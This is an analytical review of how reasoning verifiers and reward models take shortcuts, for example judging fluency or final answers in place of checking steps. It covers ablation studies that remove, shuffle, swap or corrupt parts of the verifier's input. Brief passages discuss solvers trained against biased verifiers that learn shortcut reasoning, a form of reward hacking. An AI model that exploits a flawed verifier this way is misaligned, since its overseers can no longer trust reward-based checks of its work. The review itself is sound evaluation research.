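# Shortcut learning in reasoning verifiers, and tests with altered or randomised reasoning chains

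## What a reasoning verifier does and how it can take a shortcut

A reasoning verifier is a model that scores or judges another model's step-by-step solution to a problem. Language models usually write out their steps before answering a hard question, and these steps make up a reasoning chain. Models produce chains faster than people can read them, and a wrong chain often reads as smoothly as a correct one, so developers train or prompt another model to check them. But a verifier can do well on a test without checking anything. Correct solutions tend to differ from wrong ones in several ways besides correctness, and a model that has learned those other differences will still give the right verdict most of the time.

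Researchers look for shortcuts by altering or removing the chain and measuring how the verifier's score changes. Suppose five people buy twelve pens at 3 dollars each, get 6 dollars off the bill, and split the rest equally. How much does each person pay? The chain has three steps: 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Checking the chain means judging whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it.

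### Kinds of verifier

An outcome reward model is a trained verifier that gives one score to a whole solution. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual training method. Developers sample solutions from a fixed language model, label each one correct or incorrect, and fine-tune a second model to classify them. Given a problem x and a solution y, the classifier estimates the probability r(x, y) that y is correct. Training lowers −log r(x, y) on correct solutions and −log(1 − r(x, y)) on incorrect ones. This loss has no term for individual steps. In the pens example, the model takes in the question and all three lines of the solution and returns a single score, such as 0.93.

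A process reward model (PRM) is a trained verifier that scores each step. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it as a function that takes a chain of k steps and returns k numbers between 0 and 1. The i-th number scores the correctness of step i, including whether it follows from the previous steps. Training a PRM requires a label for every step. Developers can get the labels from human annotators or a strong language model, or infer them from final answers. Inferring them is cheap, and it has consequences described below.

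An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict on a solution. It needs no special training, and the prompt sometimes includes a reference solution for comparison. The verifiers in *Generative Verifiers* fall between the types. They are language models fine-tuned to write "Yes" or "No" after a solution, in some versions after first writing a critique, and the score is the probability of "Yes".

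### Selection, training and the single score

Verifiers have two main uses. The first is best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions to the same question and the solution the verifier scores highest supplies the answer. A variant, weighted majority voting, adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. The second use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes highly scored solutions more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which are 1 if the final answer passes and 0 otherwise, from process rewards, which add up scores for the steps. Process rewards give denser feedback but are "easier to hack if mis-specified".

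A verifier's biases do more harm in training than in selection. In selection, the verifier picks some bad solutions from a fixed batch, whereas in training the solver adapts to whatever the verifier rewards. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) deliberately trains a model against a verifier with a built-in bias towards spurious features. The paper classes a chain as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes the biased verifier but fails an unbiased one. The term therefore refers to a shortcut taken by the solver, which the verifier rewards because of its bias.

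Best-of-N needs one score per solution, but a PRM gives one score per step. Suppose a PRM scores the three steps of the pens chain 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, and scores all three steps of a rival chain for the same question 0.7. The chain that best-of-N selects depends on how the step scores are combined.

| Rule | Pens chain (0.9, 0.4, 0.8) | Rival chain (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.8 | 0.7 | Pens chain |
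| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.7 | Rival chain |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | Tie |
| Product | 0.288 | 0.343 | Rival chain |

Papers differ in how they combine step scores into one score for the whole chain. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score, and *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for process reward models (PRMs) trained as yes-or-no classifiers and the minimum for PRMs with real-valued outputs. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product and found that the last step's score did slightly better.

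The best way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. If a score is the probability that a step is right, the minimum or the product makes sense, because one wrong step makes the solution wrong. If the PRM was trained on final answers, its score is closer to a forecast of whether the solution will reach the right answer, and the last forecast is based on the whole chain. Their tests support this. Using only the last step's score did significantly better than the minimum or the product for PRMs trained on final answers, and worse for PRMs trained on labels from humans or a language model.

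Scoring a response by its last step is especially open to shortcuts, because that step usually states the final answer. Using the lowest step score can have the same problem. For four open PRMs, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of responses, and they conclude that these models had drifted from judging the process to judging the outcome. Some of those final steps may have been faulty, but that can hardly explain the whole pattern, since the team's own PRMs put the minimum on the last step much less often.

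### How a verifier learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that goes with correctness in the training or test data but is not itself evidence that the steps are valid. In a training set of shopping problems like the one about the pens, the correct solutions might happen to be short and tidy and end in whole dollars, while the wrong ones are rambling and end in amounts like 6.37. A model that scores brevity, tidiness and round answers could then lower the training loss as much as one that does the arithmetic, because both would give the same scores to the same solutions. The available cues and their strength vary between data sets (length has its own section), but validity is unlikely to be the only difference between correct and incorrect solutions in a real data set.

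The final answer shows whether a solution reached the right result, but it is weaker evidence about the steps, because a solver can make a mistake and still get the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues sampled solutions with correct final answers from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and had people annotate them. A substantial share of these solutions contained errors in their steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

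PRMs are often vulnerable to this too, even though their labels attach to steps, because those labels come from final answers. In the common method, Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the chain from a given step several times and the developers count how often it reaches the reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a version where the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach that answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also used a binary version, in which a step counts as correct if any of eight continuations succeeds. If the first line of the pens chain read 12 × 3 = 46, and one of the eight continuations went back to 36 and reached the correct answer, 6, the false line would enter the training data as a correct step.

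The effect shows up in their comparison of PRMs trained on different labels. One PRM was trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels, and another on 264,000 with human labels. In best-of-8 selection, the Monte Carlo model was slightly better, with an average accuracy of 65.9 percent against 64.9, though majority voting with no verifier beat both at 66.2. On ProcessBench, a benchmark where models must find the first faulty step or judge that there is none, the Monte Carlo model did much worse, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that combines performance on faulty and correct chains. A PRM can therefore be about as good as another at picking answers but much worse at finding errors.

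The difference between judging answers and checking steps is clearest in solutions that reach the right answer despite a faulty step. On such solutions in ProcessBench, a widely used process reward model (PRM) called Math-Shepherd located the error 13.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 38.2 percent for the PRM trained on human labels and 53.9 percent for the team's new 7-billion-parameter PRM. The new model's training data included only solutions for which Monte Carlo labels and a language model's step-by-step review agreed on where the error was.

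A language model that labels steps can also be influenced by the final answer. Zeng and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model label chains, with the reference answer and definitions of good and bad steps in its prompt. They checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83 percent of the chains it had labelled fully correct. When they removed the answer and the definitions from the prompt, agreement on those chains fell to 7 percent. They removed both at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the answer alone. But if a labeller relies on the answer, a PRM trained on its labels can learn to do the same.

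A single high score on a wrong solution doesn't show whether the verifier took a shortcut or made an ordinary mistake. *Generative Verifiers* includes a solution about a cancelled cable subscription that treats "10 dollars a month each" for two services as 10 dollars for the pair. A classifier-style verifier scored it 0.999. A verifier that rewards fluent arithmetic could produce that score, but so could one that works through the steps and overlooks the word "each".

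### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

A held-out test often fails to reveal a shortcut because its solutions usually come from the same source as the training solutions, so the link between the cue and correctness holds in both. If the test solutions broke that link, the verifier's errors would reveal the shortcut.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, put this in mathematical form. Their verifier takes a problem and a chain one step at a time and answers YES or NO to the newest step. It accepts the chain if every step gets a YES, and the first NO marks the fault. The weakest goal they study is what they call a simple verifier. The learner receives chains sampled from some distribution D, each labelled as correct or marked at its first faulty step. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must come up with a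 verifier that errs on at most a fraction ε of new chains from D. If the candidate verifiers form a finite class H that includes a perfect one, a sample of

(1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

chains is enough. The proof takes two lines. A candidate with an error rate of at least ε gets through m training chains without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and there are at most |H| such candidates, so one picks m large enough to make |H|(1 − ε)^m smaller than δ. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 1 percent, about 1,840 chains will do.

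That guarantee is easy to obtain, but it covers only chains from D. Suppose that in D every first faulty step contains the word "clearly" and no sound step does. The rule "reject at the first 'clearly'" then has an error rate of zero and even locates the faults, so it will score perfectly on any test set from D, however large. But if the word is deleted from a faulty chain, the rule accepts it. Balcan and colleagues describe the same limit when a solver uses the verifier's feedback. A solver told that step 4 is wrong will rewrite step 4 and try again until something passes, and by then the feedback has changed the distribution, so the solver's chains are no longer samples from D.

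Their stronger goal is a "trustable" verifier. On most problems, it must accept the correct chains that a gold-standard reasoner would write and reject every faulty chain, including kinds that never appeared in training. The "clearly" rule fails this at once. The guarantee has a price:

- The learner needs the gold-standard reasoner's chains for its training problems, and a perfectly sound chain that this reasoner would not have written gets no credit.
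- The set of possible steps must be finite. When each problem has only a few correct chains, the learner makes its negative examples by taking each correct beginning and attaching every wrong next step. The formula above then still holds, counted in problems.
- When a problem may have many correct chains and the learner sees one of them at random, the number of examples can grow in proportion to |H| itself. For a million candidates that means something on the order of a million examples, unless the class of verifiers has special structure.

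When reasoning is written in ordinary language, nobody can list every wrong next step, so the trustable verifier is more useful as a standard for comparison than as a method for building verifiers. It shows how much a test on sampled chains leaves out.

PRMs lose much of their value outside the subjects they were trained on. Zeng and colleagues used PRMs trained on mathematics to weight votes among 16 solutions per question. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the better of the two they highlight, improved on plain majority voting by 4.8 points in mathematics, 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history. Missing knowledge could explain this drop as well as shortcuts could, since a PRM needs to know some history to check a step about history.

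### The logic of ablation

An ablation deliberately takes the verifier outside D by removing or changing one part of its input and holding the rest fixed. If a verifier really checks steps, its score should stay about the same when an edit leaves the solution's correctness unchanged (a label-preserving change), and drop when an edit breaks a step. Both expectations need to be tested, because a verifier that returns 0.5 for everything meets the first perfectly, and one that gives a lower score to any unfamiliar wording will often meet the second.

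A useful summary of a verifier's performance is the discrimination gap, its acceptance rate on correct chains minus its acceptance rate on faulty ones. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct chains and 20 percent of faulty ones, the gap is 70 points. If deleting the question changes those rates to 80 and 25 percent, the gap is still 55 points, so most of the separation evidently did not depend on the question. This does not prove that the verifier takes a shortcut, because some errors, such as 12 × 3 = 46, can be recognised without the question. An ablation shows which parts of the input a verdict depends on, but explaining why takes further argument. A drop in score after a step is corrupted can also mislead, for instance when the verifier is re-solving, that is, working out the answer itself and comparing answers without reading the steps.

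The method is older than reasoning verifiers. In natural language inference, a system decides whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on the hypothesis alone, which should not be enough to determine the label. The model still did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten data sets. On SNLI, a large set written by crowd workers, it scored 69.0 percent, compared with 34.3 percent for always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67 percent on SNLI with a simple word-counting classifier. They identified some of the cues, finding that negation was associated with contradiction and that long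 hypotheses tended to be neutral. When they tested systems that read both sentences on only the examples their classifier had got wrong, the best system's score fell from 86.5 percent to 72.7 percent. They concluded that supervised models will exploit "shortcuts in the data" where these exist.

These partial-input baselines test whether the data contains a shortcut. Poliak and colleagues trained a new model on half the input, and their result proves that a shortcut was available. To learn whether a particular verifier uses it, we need an ablation, which leaves that verifier unchanged and alters its input.

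Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) introduced shuffled steps as a test in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic metrics for step-by-step reasoning. They altered half of the reference chains in six data sets by rule: they repeated a step, removed one, negated one, changed a number, or turned the order 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, 2. Then they measured how well each metric separated the altered chains from the intact ones. They classed shuffling as a coherence error. They tested metrics built on text similarity, contradiction and fluency, not verifiers trained to predict correctness. The metrics did worse on one logic data set, which *ROSCOE* attributes to steps that can come in any order and still lead to the right answer.

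### Five versions of the pens chain

Most of the experiments on verifiers use some version of the following edits. The notebook problem in the third row has the answer 10.

| Version | Question | Chain | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Pens | 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | Nothing |
| Shuffled | Pens | 30 ÷ 5 = 6; 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30 | The order |
| Mismatched | 8 notebooks at 4 dollars, 2 dollars off, shared by 3 people | 12 × 3 = 36; 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | The chain answers another question |
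| Wrong step, wrong answer | Pens | 12 × 3 = 46; 46 − 6 = 40; 40 ÷ 5 = 8 | First step; the error carries through |
| Wrong step, right answer | Pens | 12 × 3 = 46; 36 − 6 = 30; 30 ÷ 5 = 6 | First step; the second ignores it |

The last two rows have the same false first line. A verifier that checks steps rejects both chains. One that relies on the final answer rejects the chain that ends in 8 but accepts the chain that ends in 6, and one that relies on layout accepts both. Every line in the mismatched row is correct arithmetic, so a verifier can detect the fault only by comparing the chain with the question.

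In the shuffled row, all three equations are still true, but the chain divides 30 by 5 before any line has produced the 30. It passes if every line only has to be true, but fails if every line has to follow from the ones before it. Shuffling also moves the answer, 6, from the last line to the first. A PRM with last-step scoring now bases its verdict on the line 36 − 6 = 30, so its score could fall because the order is broken or just because the answer is missing from the end.

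## Removing the question or the steps from a reward model's input

A verifier that compares a solution with its question should perform worse without the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input of four open reward models for mathematics and found that this changed the scores less than any other edit they made. They concluded that these models judge whether a solution is coherent rather than whether it is a valid answer to the problem, but their experiment supports only part of that conclusion.

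### The edits and the measures

Two of the four models are PRMs with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun. The other two, an outcome reward model and a PRM, come from the open-source project RLHFlow and have 8 billion parameters each. RLHFlow inferred its PRM's step labels from final answers, using the Math-Shepherd method. The questions come from five data sets: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems), Minerva Math (university-level science problems), OlympiadBench, and an English version of China's 2023 university entrance exam.

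Xu and colleagues edited the input in six ways and left the reward models as they were:

- **Question removed.** The model sees only the solution.
- **Question swapped.** The solution stands beside a question from another problem, which makes it a mismatched chain.
- **Numbers changed.** Random values replace the numbers in the question, so "twelve pens at 3 dollars" might become "forty pens at 7 dollars". The solution stays the same.
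- **First half of the steps cut.**
- **Last half of the steps cut.** The final answer usually goes too.
- **All steps cut.** Only the box with the final answer is left.

The simplest of the study's three measures of the effect is the absolute change |r − r\*|, where r is the score with the full input and r\* is the score after the edit. For this measure, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model wrote 32 solutions per question, and the smaller Skywork model scored them.

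The second measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the N solutions to a question by their original scores and again by their new scores, and let d be the difference between a solution's two ranks. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)).

If the top two of four solutions swap ranks, ρ is still 0.8, but best-of-4 picks a different solution. The third measure is therefore best-of-N accuracy.

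The three measures can give different results. If an edit lowers every score by 0.2, the absolute change is 0.2, but the ranking and the selected solution stay the same. For the PRMs, all three use the score of the last step. Skywork's own evaluation averages the scores of all steps, which gives less weight to the line with the final answer.

### What moved the scores

Of the changes to the question, removing it affected the scores least, swapping it affected them more, and changing its numbers affected them most, especially on GSM8K. Of the cuts to the steps, removing the last half often affected the scores more than removing the first half, and leaving only the answer affected them most. Xu and colleagues plot these results as distributions and give no averages.

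The rankings followed a similar pattern. With 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per question, removing the question changed the ranking least. Cutting the first half of the steps or swapping the question changed it much more.

The best-of-N results are the easiest to interpret because they are reported as numbers. The Skywork models chose among solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a strong generator, while the RLHFlow models chose among solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a weak one. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

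| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow outcome model, best of 8 | RLHFlow PRM, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator alone) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Full | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps cut | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of steps cut | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
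| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, the paper reports averages of 64.5 with the last half cut and 64.7 with a swapped question, but averaging the paper's columns gives 65.5 and 64.5, respectively. Xu and colleagues ran no best-of-N test with changed numbers or with the answer alone.

### Little room for a drop

Even with its full input, the smaller Skywork model adds only 2.1 points to the generator's accuracy, so it has little gain to lose when the question is removed. Xu and colleagues point out that it loses only 0.4 points. The generator alone scores 95.7 on GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues drew eight solutions per question from the same generator and found at least one correct answer for 98.1 percent of GSM8K questions, so a perfect selector choosing among eight solutions would gain about 2.4 points there.

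The harder data sets leave more room for a verifier to improve accuracy, but the Skywork models gain little of it. Across the four data sets in the table, Zhang and colleagues' figures give a ceiling of 74.8 percent for eight solutions and 67.4 percent for majority voting. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the two Skywork models reached 66.2 and 66.7 percent with eight solutions. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that these verifiers improved accuracy no more than majority voting would.

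Differences of half a point are also hard to tell from noise. On 500 questions, an accuracy of 85 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing two conditions on the same solutions is more precise, but the paper gives no error bars, and some of its numbers look odd. On MATH500, the smaller Skywork model scored 84.6 percent with the full input, but its best result, 87.0 percent, came with eight solutions and the last half of every chain removed. That gap is probably noise, since hiding the end of a solution is unlikely to help a verifier.

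The weak generator gives a better test because the RLHFlow outcome model adds 10.4 points there. Removing the question reduces that gain by 3.0 points, as much as removing the first half of the steps and slightly more than removing the last half. On GSM8K alone, removing the question lowers the model's accuracy from 74.7 to 68.6 percent. For the RLHFlow PRM, the question is the least important part of the input, but only by a small margin. Removing it lowers accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 2.2 for the first half of the steps.

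Both the generator and the reward models differ between the two halves of the experiment, so it would help to test the Skywork models with a weak generator. Skywork's own tests suggest there would be larger gains to measure. When choosing among 64 solutions, its 7-billion-parameter PRM raised the average score over seven benchmarks from 36.9 to 50.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 56.5 to 61.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B.

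### Solutions that restate the question

Removing the question should often have little effect on the performance of a verifier that checks every step, because solutions tend to repeat what the question said. Skywork's instructions for its PRMs include a GSM8K problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. Both example solutions restate all four numbers, what each one stands for, and what the problem asks for, so a person who had never seen the question could check either solution from beginning to end.

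A reader who can't see the question can't check whether the solution restated it correctly. One faulty chain for the pens problem begins 12 × 3 = 46, which is wrong whatever the question was. Another leaves out the discount and calculates 12 × 3 = 36, then 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2. Its arithmetic is correct, so the mistake can't be seen without the question. Removing the question should therefore make a verifier that really checks the reasoning less accurate only on solutions where the solver dropped, invented or misread a condition.

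*RCOT* (2023), a method for correcting a language model's reasoning, uses the same fact. A model reconstructs the problem from the solution alone, then compares the reconstruction with the original. Differences reveal conditions that the solver overlooked, made up or misunderstood. The method depends on solutions containing enough of the question to rebuild it, and it needs the original question to catch these faults.

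This could explain why the question mattered more with the weak generator. A 1-billion-parameter model probably misreads problems more often than a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, so more of its errors can be found only by reading the question. Xu and colleagues didn't sort the errors by type, so this is a guess. Sorting them would be a good test of the objection. If a verifier uses the question, removing it should make the verifier start to accept the chain with the forgotten discount, but it should still reject 12 × 3 = 46. A verifier that never used the question should treat both the same as before.

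Best-of-N also hides some of what the question contributes, because it compares only solutions to the same question. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) shows this algebraically. If r(x, y) is the score of solution y to question x, adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the question does not change the order of that question's solutions. A verifier's scores could therefore stop reflecting which questions are hard without changing the best-of-N result.

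They also show that such a loss can be large, though for reward models that rate helpfulness rather than correctness. With the real prompts, the correlation between a model's average score for a prompt and the average human rating ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. They caution that the fixed instruction may be unfamiliar input. Still, such a loss matters to anyone who uses a verifier to accept or reject single solutions at a fixed threshold.

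Work on natural language inference shows the risk of reading too much into tests that remove part of the input. After the hypothesis-only results of Poliak, Gururangan and their colleagues, many people suspected that models trained on both sentences ignored the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this suspicion in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 600 examples likely to contain cues that give away the label and rewrote the context so that the correct label changed, while leaving the sentence with the cues as it was. A standard model that saw the whole input got between 75 and 90 percent right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42 percent for the eighth, from neutral to entailment.

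A model can do well without part of its input and still use that part when it is present. But *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), which covered more tasks, found that some models trained on full inputs do rely on cues in the rest of the input, depending on the task and the data. Finding out whether a given model does this requires changing the question rather than removing it.

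### Swapped questions and changed numbers

Xu and colleagues also tested mismatched chains, and the results do not fit their conclusion well. A perfect checker would score every mismatched chain near zero and choose among them roughly at random, so best-of-N accuracy would fall to about the generator's own. This happened with three of the four models. Accuracy fell to 24.0 and 23.2 with the two RLHFlow models, against 24.8 for the generator alone, and to 64.5 with the larger Skywork model, against 64.4.

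Xu and colleagues interpret this collapse as more evidence that the models prioritise consistent structure over understanding the problem. But a verifier that ignored the question would have made the same choices whichever question it saw, so these three models evidently compare the solution with the question in some way when given one. Not every PRM does. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) later found that swapping the question sharply lowered the larger Skywork model's scores but barely changed a Qwen PRM's.

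The comparison may be shallow, though. A verifier could look for the solution's numbers in the question and mark the solution down when they are missing. That would explain why changing the question's numbers moved the scores a great deal, but so would checking the solution, since multiplying 12 by 3 is wrong if the pens now cost 7 dollars. Random new numbers can't separate these explanations, but swapping the roles of the existing numbers could. For example, if five people shared the pens and got 6 dollars off in the original question, six people would share them and get 5 dollars off in the edited one. A verifier that only matches numbers would still accept the old solution, while one that checks it against the question would reject it.

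The large effect on GSM8K also doesn't help decide whether the verifier checks the reasoning or matches numbers. Solutions to easy problems are mostly correct and start with high scores, so their scores can drop a lot. Many OlympiadBench solutions are already wrong, and a good verifier gives them low scores before any change is made. The absolute change would therefore be larger on GSM8K in either case.

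The smaller Skywork model's scores moved less when the whole question was swapped than when only the numbers changed. A verifier should reject the solution in both cases, so this model probably kept giving high scores to some solutions unrelated to the question. Its best-of-16 results point the same way. It scored 66.5 with the right question and 65.4 with a swapped one, against 64.4 with no verifier, so it kept about half of its small gain over the generator when the questions were swapped. That margin is well within the noise, but this is the best evidence in the paper for a verifier that rewards a solution's internal consistency regardless of the question.

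### Cut chains

Xu and colleagues also argue that the models depend on complete reasoning, because removing steps has a large effect on their scores. But without its first half, the pens chain may begin with 30 ÷ 5 = 6, with no explanation of the 30. A checker should mark that down as unsupported. A model that has only learned what solutions usually look like would also mark it down, because it has hardly ever seen one that starts in the middle. The drop in score therefore can't be used to distinguish between the two.

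Cutting the last half of a chain raises a different problem for the PRMs. The shortened chain is ordinary input for them, and they give it the same score they would give at the halfway point of the full chain. But the scores of the Skywork and RLHFlow PRMs are forecasts of the final answer, and a forecast made halfway through should differ from one made at the end, so a change in score doesn't show whether the PRM was using the steps.

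Given only the first half of each chain, the RLHFlow outcome model still chose well enough to reach 32.6 percent, about three quarters of its usual gain over the generator, even though half-finished solutions are unfamiliar to it. Except in short chains that reach the answer early, it had no final answer to use. So something in the early steps separates good solutions from bad ones, and the model isn't simply re-solving the problem and comparing answers, or just judging whether the final number looks plausible. The difference could be real mistakes, or it could be that a weak generator's failed attempts look clumsy from the first line.

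The answer-only edit changed the scores most, which suggests that the answer alone isn't enough. But a lone boxed number is so unlike the training data that its score could be almost anything. Whether the scores still rank right answers above wrong ones matters more, and the missing best-of-N test would have shown this. If the smaller Skywork model had kept its full gain with only the question and the answer, that would have been strong evidence that it didn't need the steps.

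### Coherence and validity

None of the six edits produces a complete chain that is coherent but invalid on its own terms, such as one with a plausible false step that later steps build on. The experiment therefore can't show that the models prefer coherence to validity. The two also largely overlap in school mathematics. A solution is valid if it states its givens correctly, every line is true and each line follows from the ones before, so a verifier that judged coherence this strictly would be checking validity.

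On problems like these, with a strong generator, a reward model can select solutions about as well without the question as with it. Good best-of-N results in this setting are therefore not evidence that the model checks whether a solution answers the question.

Xu and colleagues also suggest that current reward models may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying them. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct support for this than the ablations do. They tested the same Skywork and RLHFlow PRMs on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. The larger Skywork model found the faulty step in an average of 27.8 percent of cases across four data sets, but one set has only seven cases. With all 521 solutions weighted equally, it found the faulty step in about 17 percent, and the RLHFlow PRM did so in about 12 percent.

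## Rewording sound reasoning and corrupting it

Removing part of a verifier's input leaves an incomplete solution, and it is often unclear what score that solution deserves. Tiwari and colleagues kept the solutions complete. Some of their edits changed only the wording, and others made the solution wrong, or wrong for its question. They tested two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, the larger Skywork model and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They concluded that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning, but their measurements fit that description poorly, at least for the Qwen model.

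### Eight edits

Tiwari and colleagues took the original solutions from ProcessBench and call the edited collection PRM-BiasBench. The table illustrates the edits with the pens problem, assuming its first step reads "Multiply 12 pens by 3 dollars to get 36 dollars." The last two columns give the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets. A change of −0.20 means the edited version scored 0.20 lower than the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

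| Edit | Example | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | "Twelve pens at 3 dollars apiece come to 36 dollars." | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | "To find the full price, we take the 12 pens and multiply them by 3 dollars, which gives us 36 dollars." | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | "12 × 3 = 36." | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within the step | "The pens cost 36 dollars, since 12 × 3 = 36." | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
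| Question swapped | The pens chain beside the notebook question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | Nine pens at 8 dollars; the chain stays the same | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| False assumption added | "Assuming that each person buys at least three pens, we continue." | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | The chain alone | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

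Tiwari and colleagues class the last four edits as altering the meaning. One of these, removing the question, doesn't really belong with the other three, because it doesn't make a correct solution wrong.

The study uses the score of the last step as the solution score for the Skywork PRM, and the lowest score of any step for the Qwen PRM. One low-scoring step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score with Qwen, while with Skywork it matters only if it also lowers the score of the last step.

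### How the edits were checked

GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, made and checked the edits. For the rewording edits, it had to confirm that only the language had changed, not the calculations, results or logic. For the damaging edits, it had to confirm that the intended damage was there. People then inspected the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5 and removed those where something else had gone wrong.

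This last check selects pairs for human review by how much the PRM's own score changes, which biases the results. Suppose GPT-4o introduces an arithmetic error while rewording a step and then fails to detect it. If the PRM's score falls by 0.6, a person reviews the pair and removes it. If the PRM also misses the error, the pair stays and counts as evidence that rewording doesn't affect the PRM. Among the damaging edits, an added assumption might happen to be true. A good verifier would then leave the score unchanged, so nobody would review the pair and it would count as a missed error. Both biases favour the paper's conclusion that PRMs are insensitive to wording and miss logical errors.

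*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark, suggests how often such slips happen. It also used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged just over 92 percent of the edits correct and reasonable. If PRM-BiasBench has a similar error rate, bad edits can't explain the largest differences in the table.

The starting solutions are a bigger uncertainty, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report which solutions from *ProcessBench* they edited. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built that collection from 3,400 solutions by twelve open models. Experts found errors in 2,221 of the solutions, marking the first faulty step in each, and found none in the other 1,179. On the whole collection, a perfect verifier that scored sound solutions 1 and faulty ones 0 would show an average drop of only 0.35 after a damaging edit,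 because the faulty solutions' scores couldn't fall any further.

Qwen's score fell by an average of 0.85 when numbers were changed, so the original solutions must have averaged at least 0.85, and Qwen must have accepted most of them. Skywork probably started lower, since in tests by Zhang and colleagues it accepted only 32 percent of the sound OlympiadBench solutions in ProcessBench, while Qwen accepted 86 percent. A drop of 0.45 from 0.5 would be an almost complete rejection, but from 0.95 it would leave a middling score. The table's two columns are hard to compare without the starting scores, so it is safer to compare edits within one column.

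### What rewording did

None of the four rewording edits lowered the average score by more than 0.04. The standard deviations are also small, so large rises and falls aren't cancelling out in the averages. Neither PRM depends much on how an ordinary solution is worded.

That includes wordiness, although length is a strong cue for verifiers in some other studies. The edits in *PRM-BiasBench* made individual steps longer or shorter without adding steps or changing their order. *EST-PRM* (2026) found that PRMs are vulnerable to structural changes that don't affect a chain's correctness, and that different models fail in different ways.

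A small average change can still matter in best-of-N selection. If most candidates score about 0.98, a shift of 0.02 is enough to change the winner.

A verifier that only detects fluency would pass the rewording test as easily as a good verifier, because the reworded solutions are as fluent as the originals. Distinguishing the two verifiers requires edits that damage the reasoning.

### Two accounts of the swapped questions

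For swapped questions, the main text of the paper is inconsistent with the table in its appendix. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalises mismatched chains, with the most common change at about −0.8, while Qwen largely fails to detect them. In the table, Qwen has the larger average drop, 0.32 against 0.20 for Skywork.

An average can hide a lot, so it is worth asking whether both accounts could be true. If a set of numbers has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of them that lie at least k below the mean can't exceed

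σ² / (σ² + k²).

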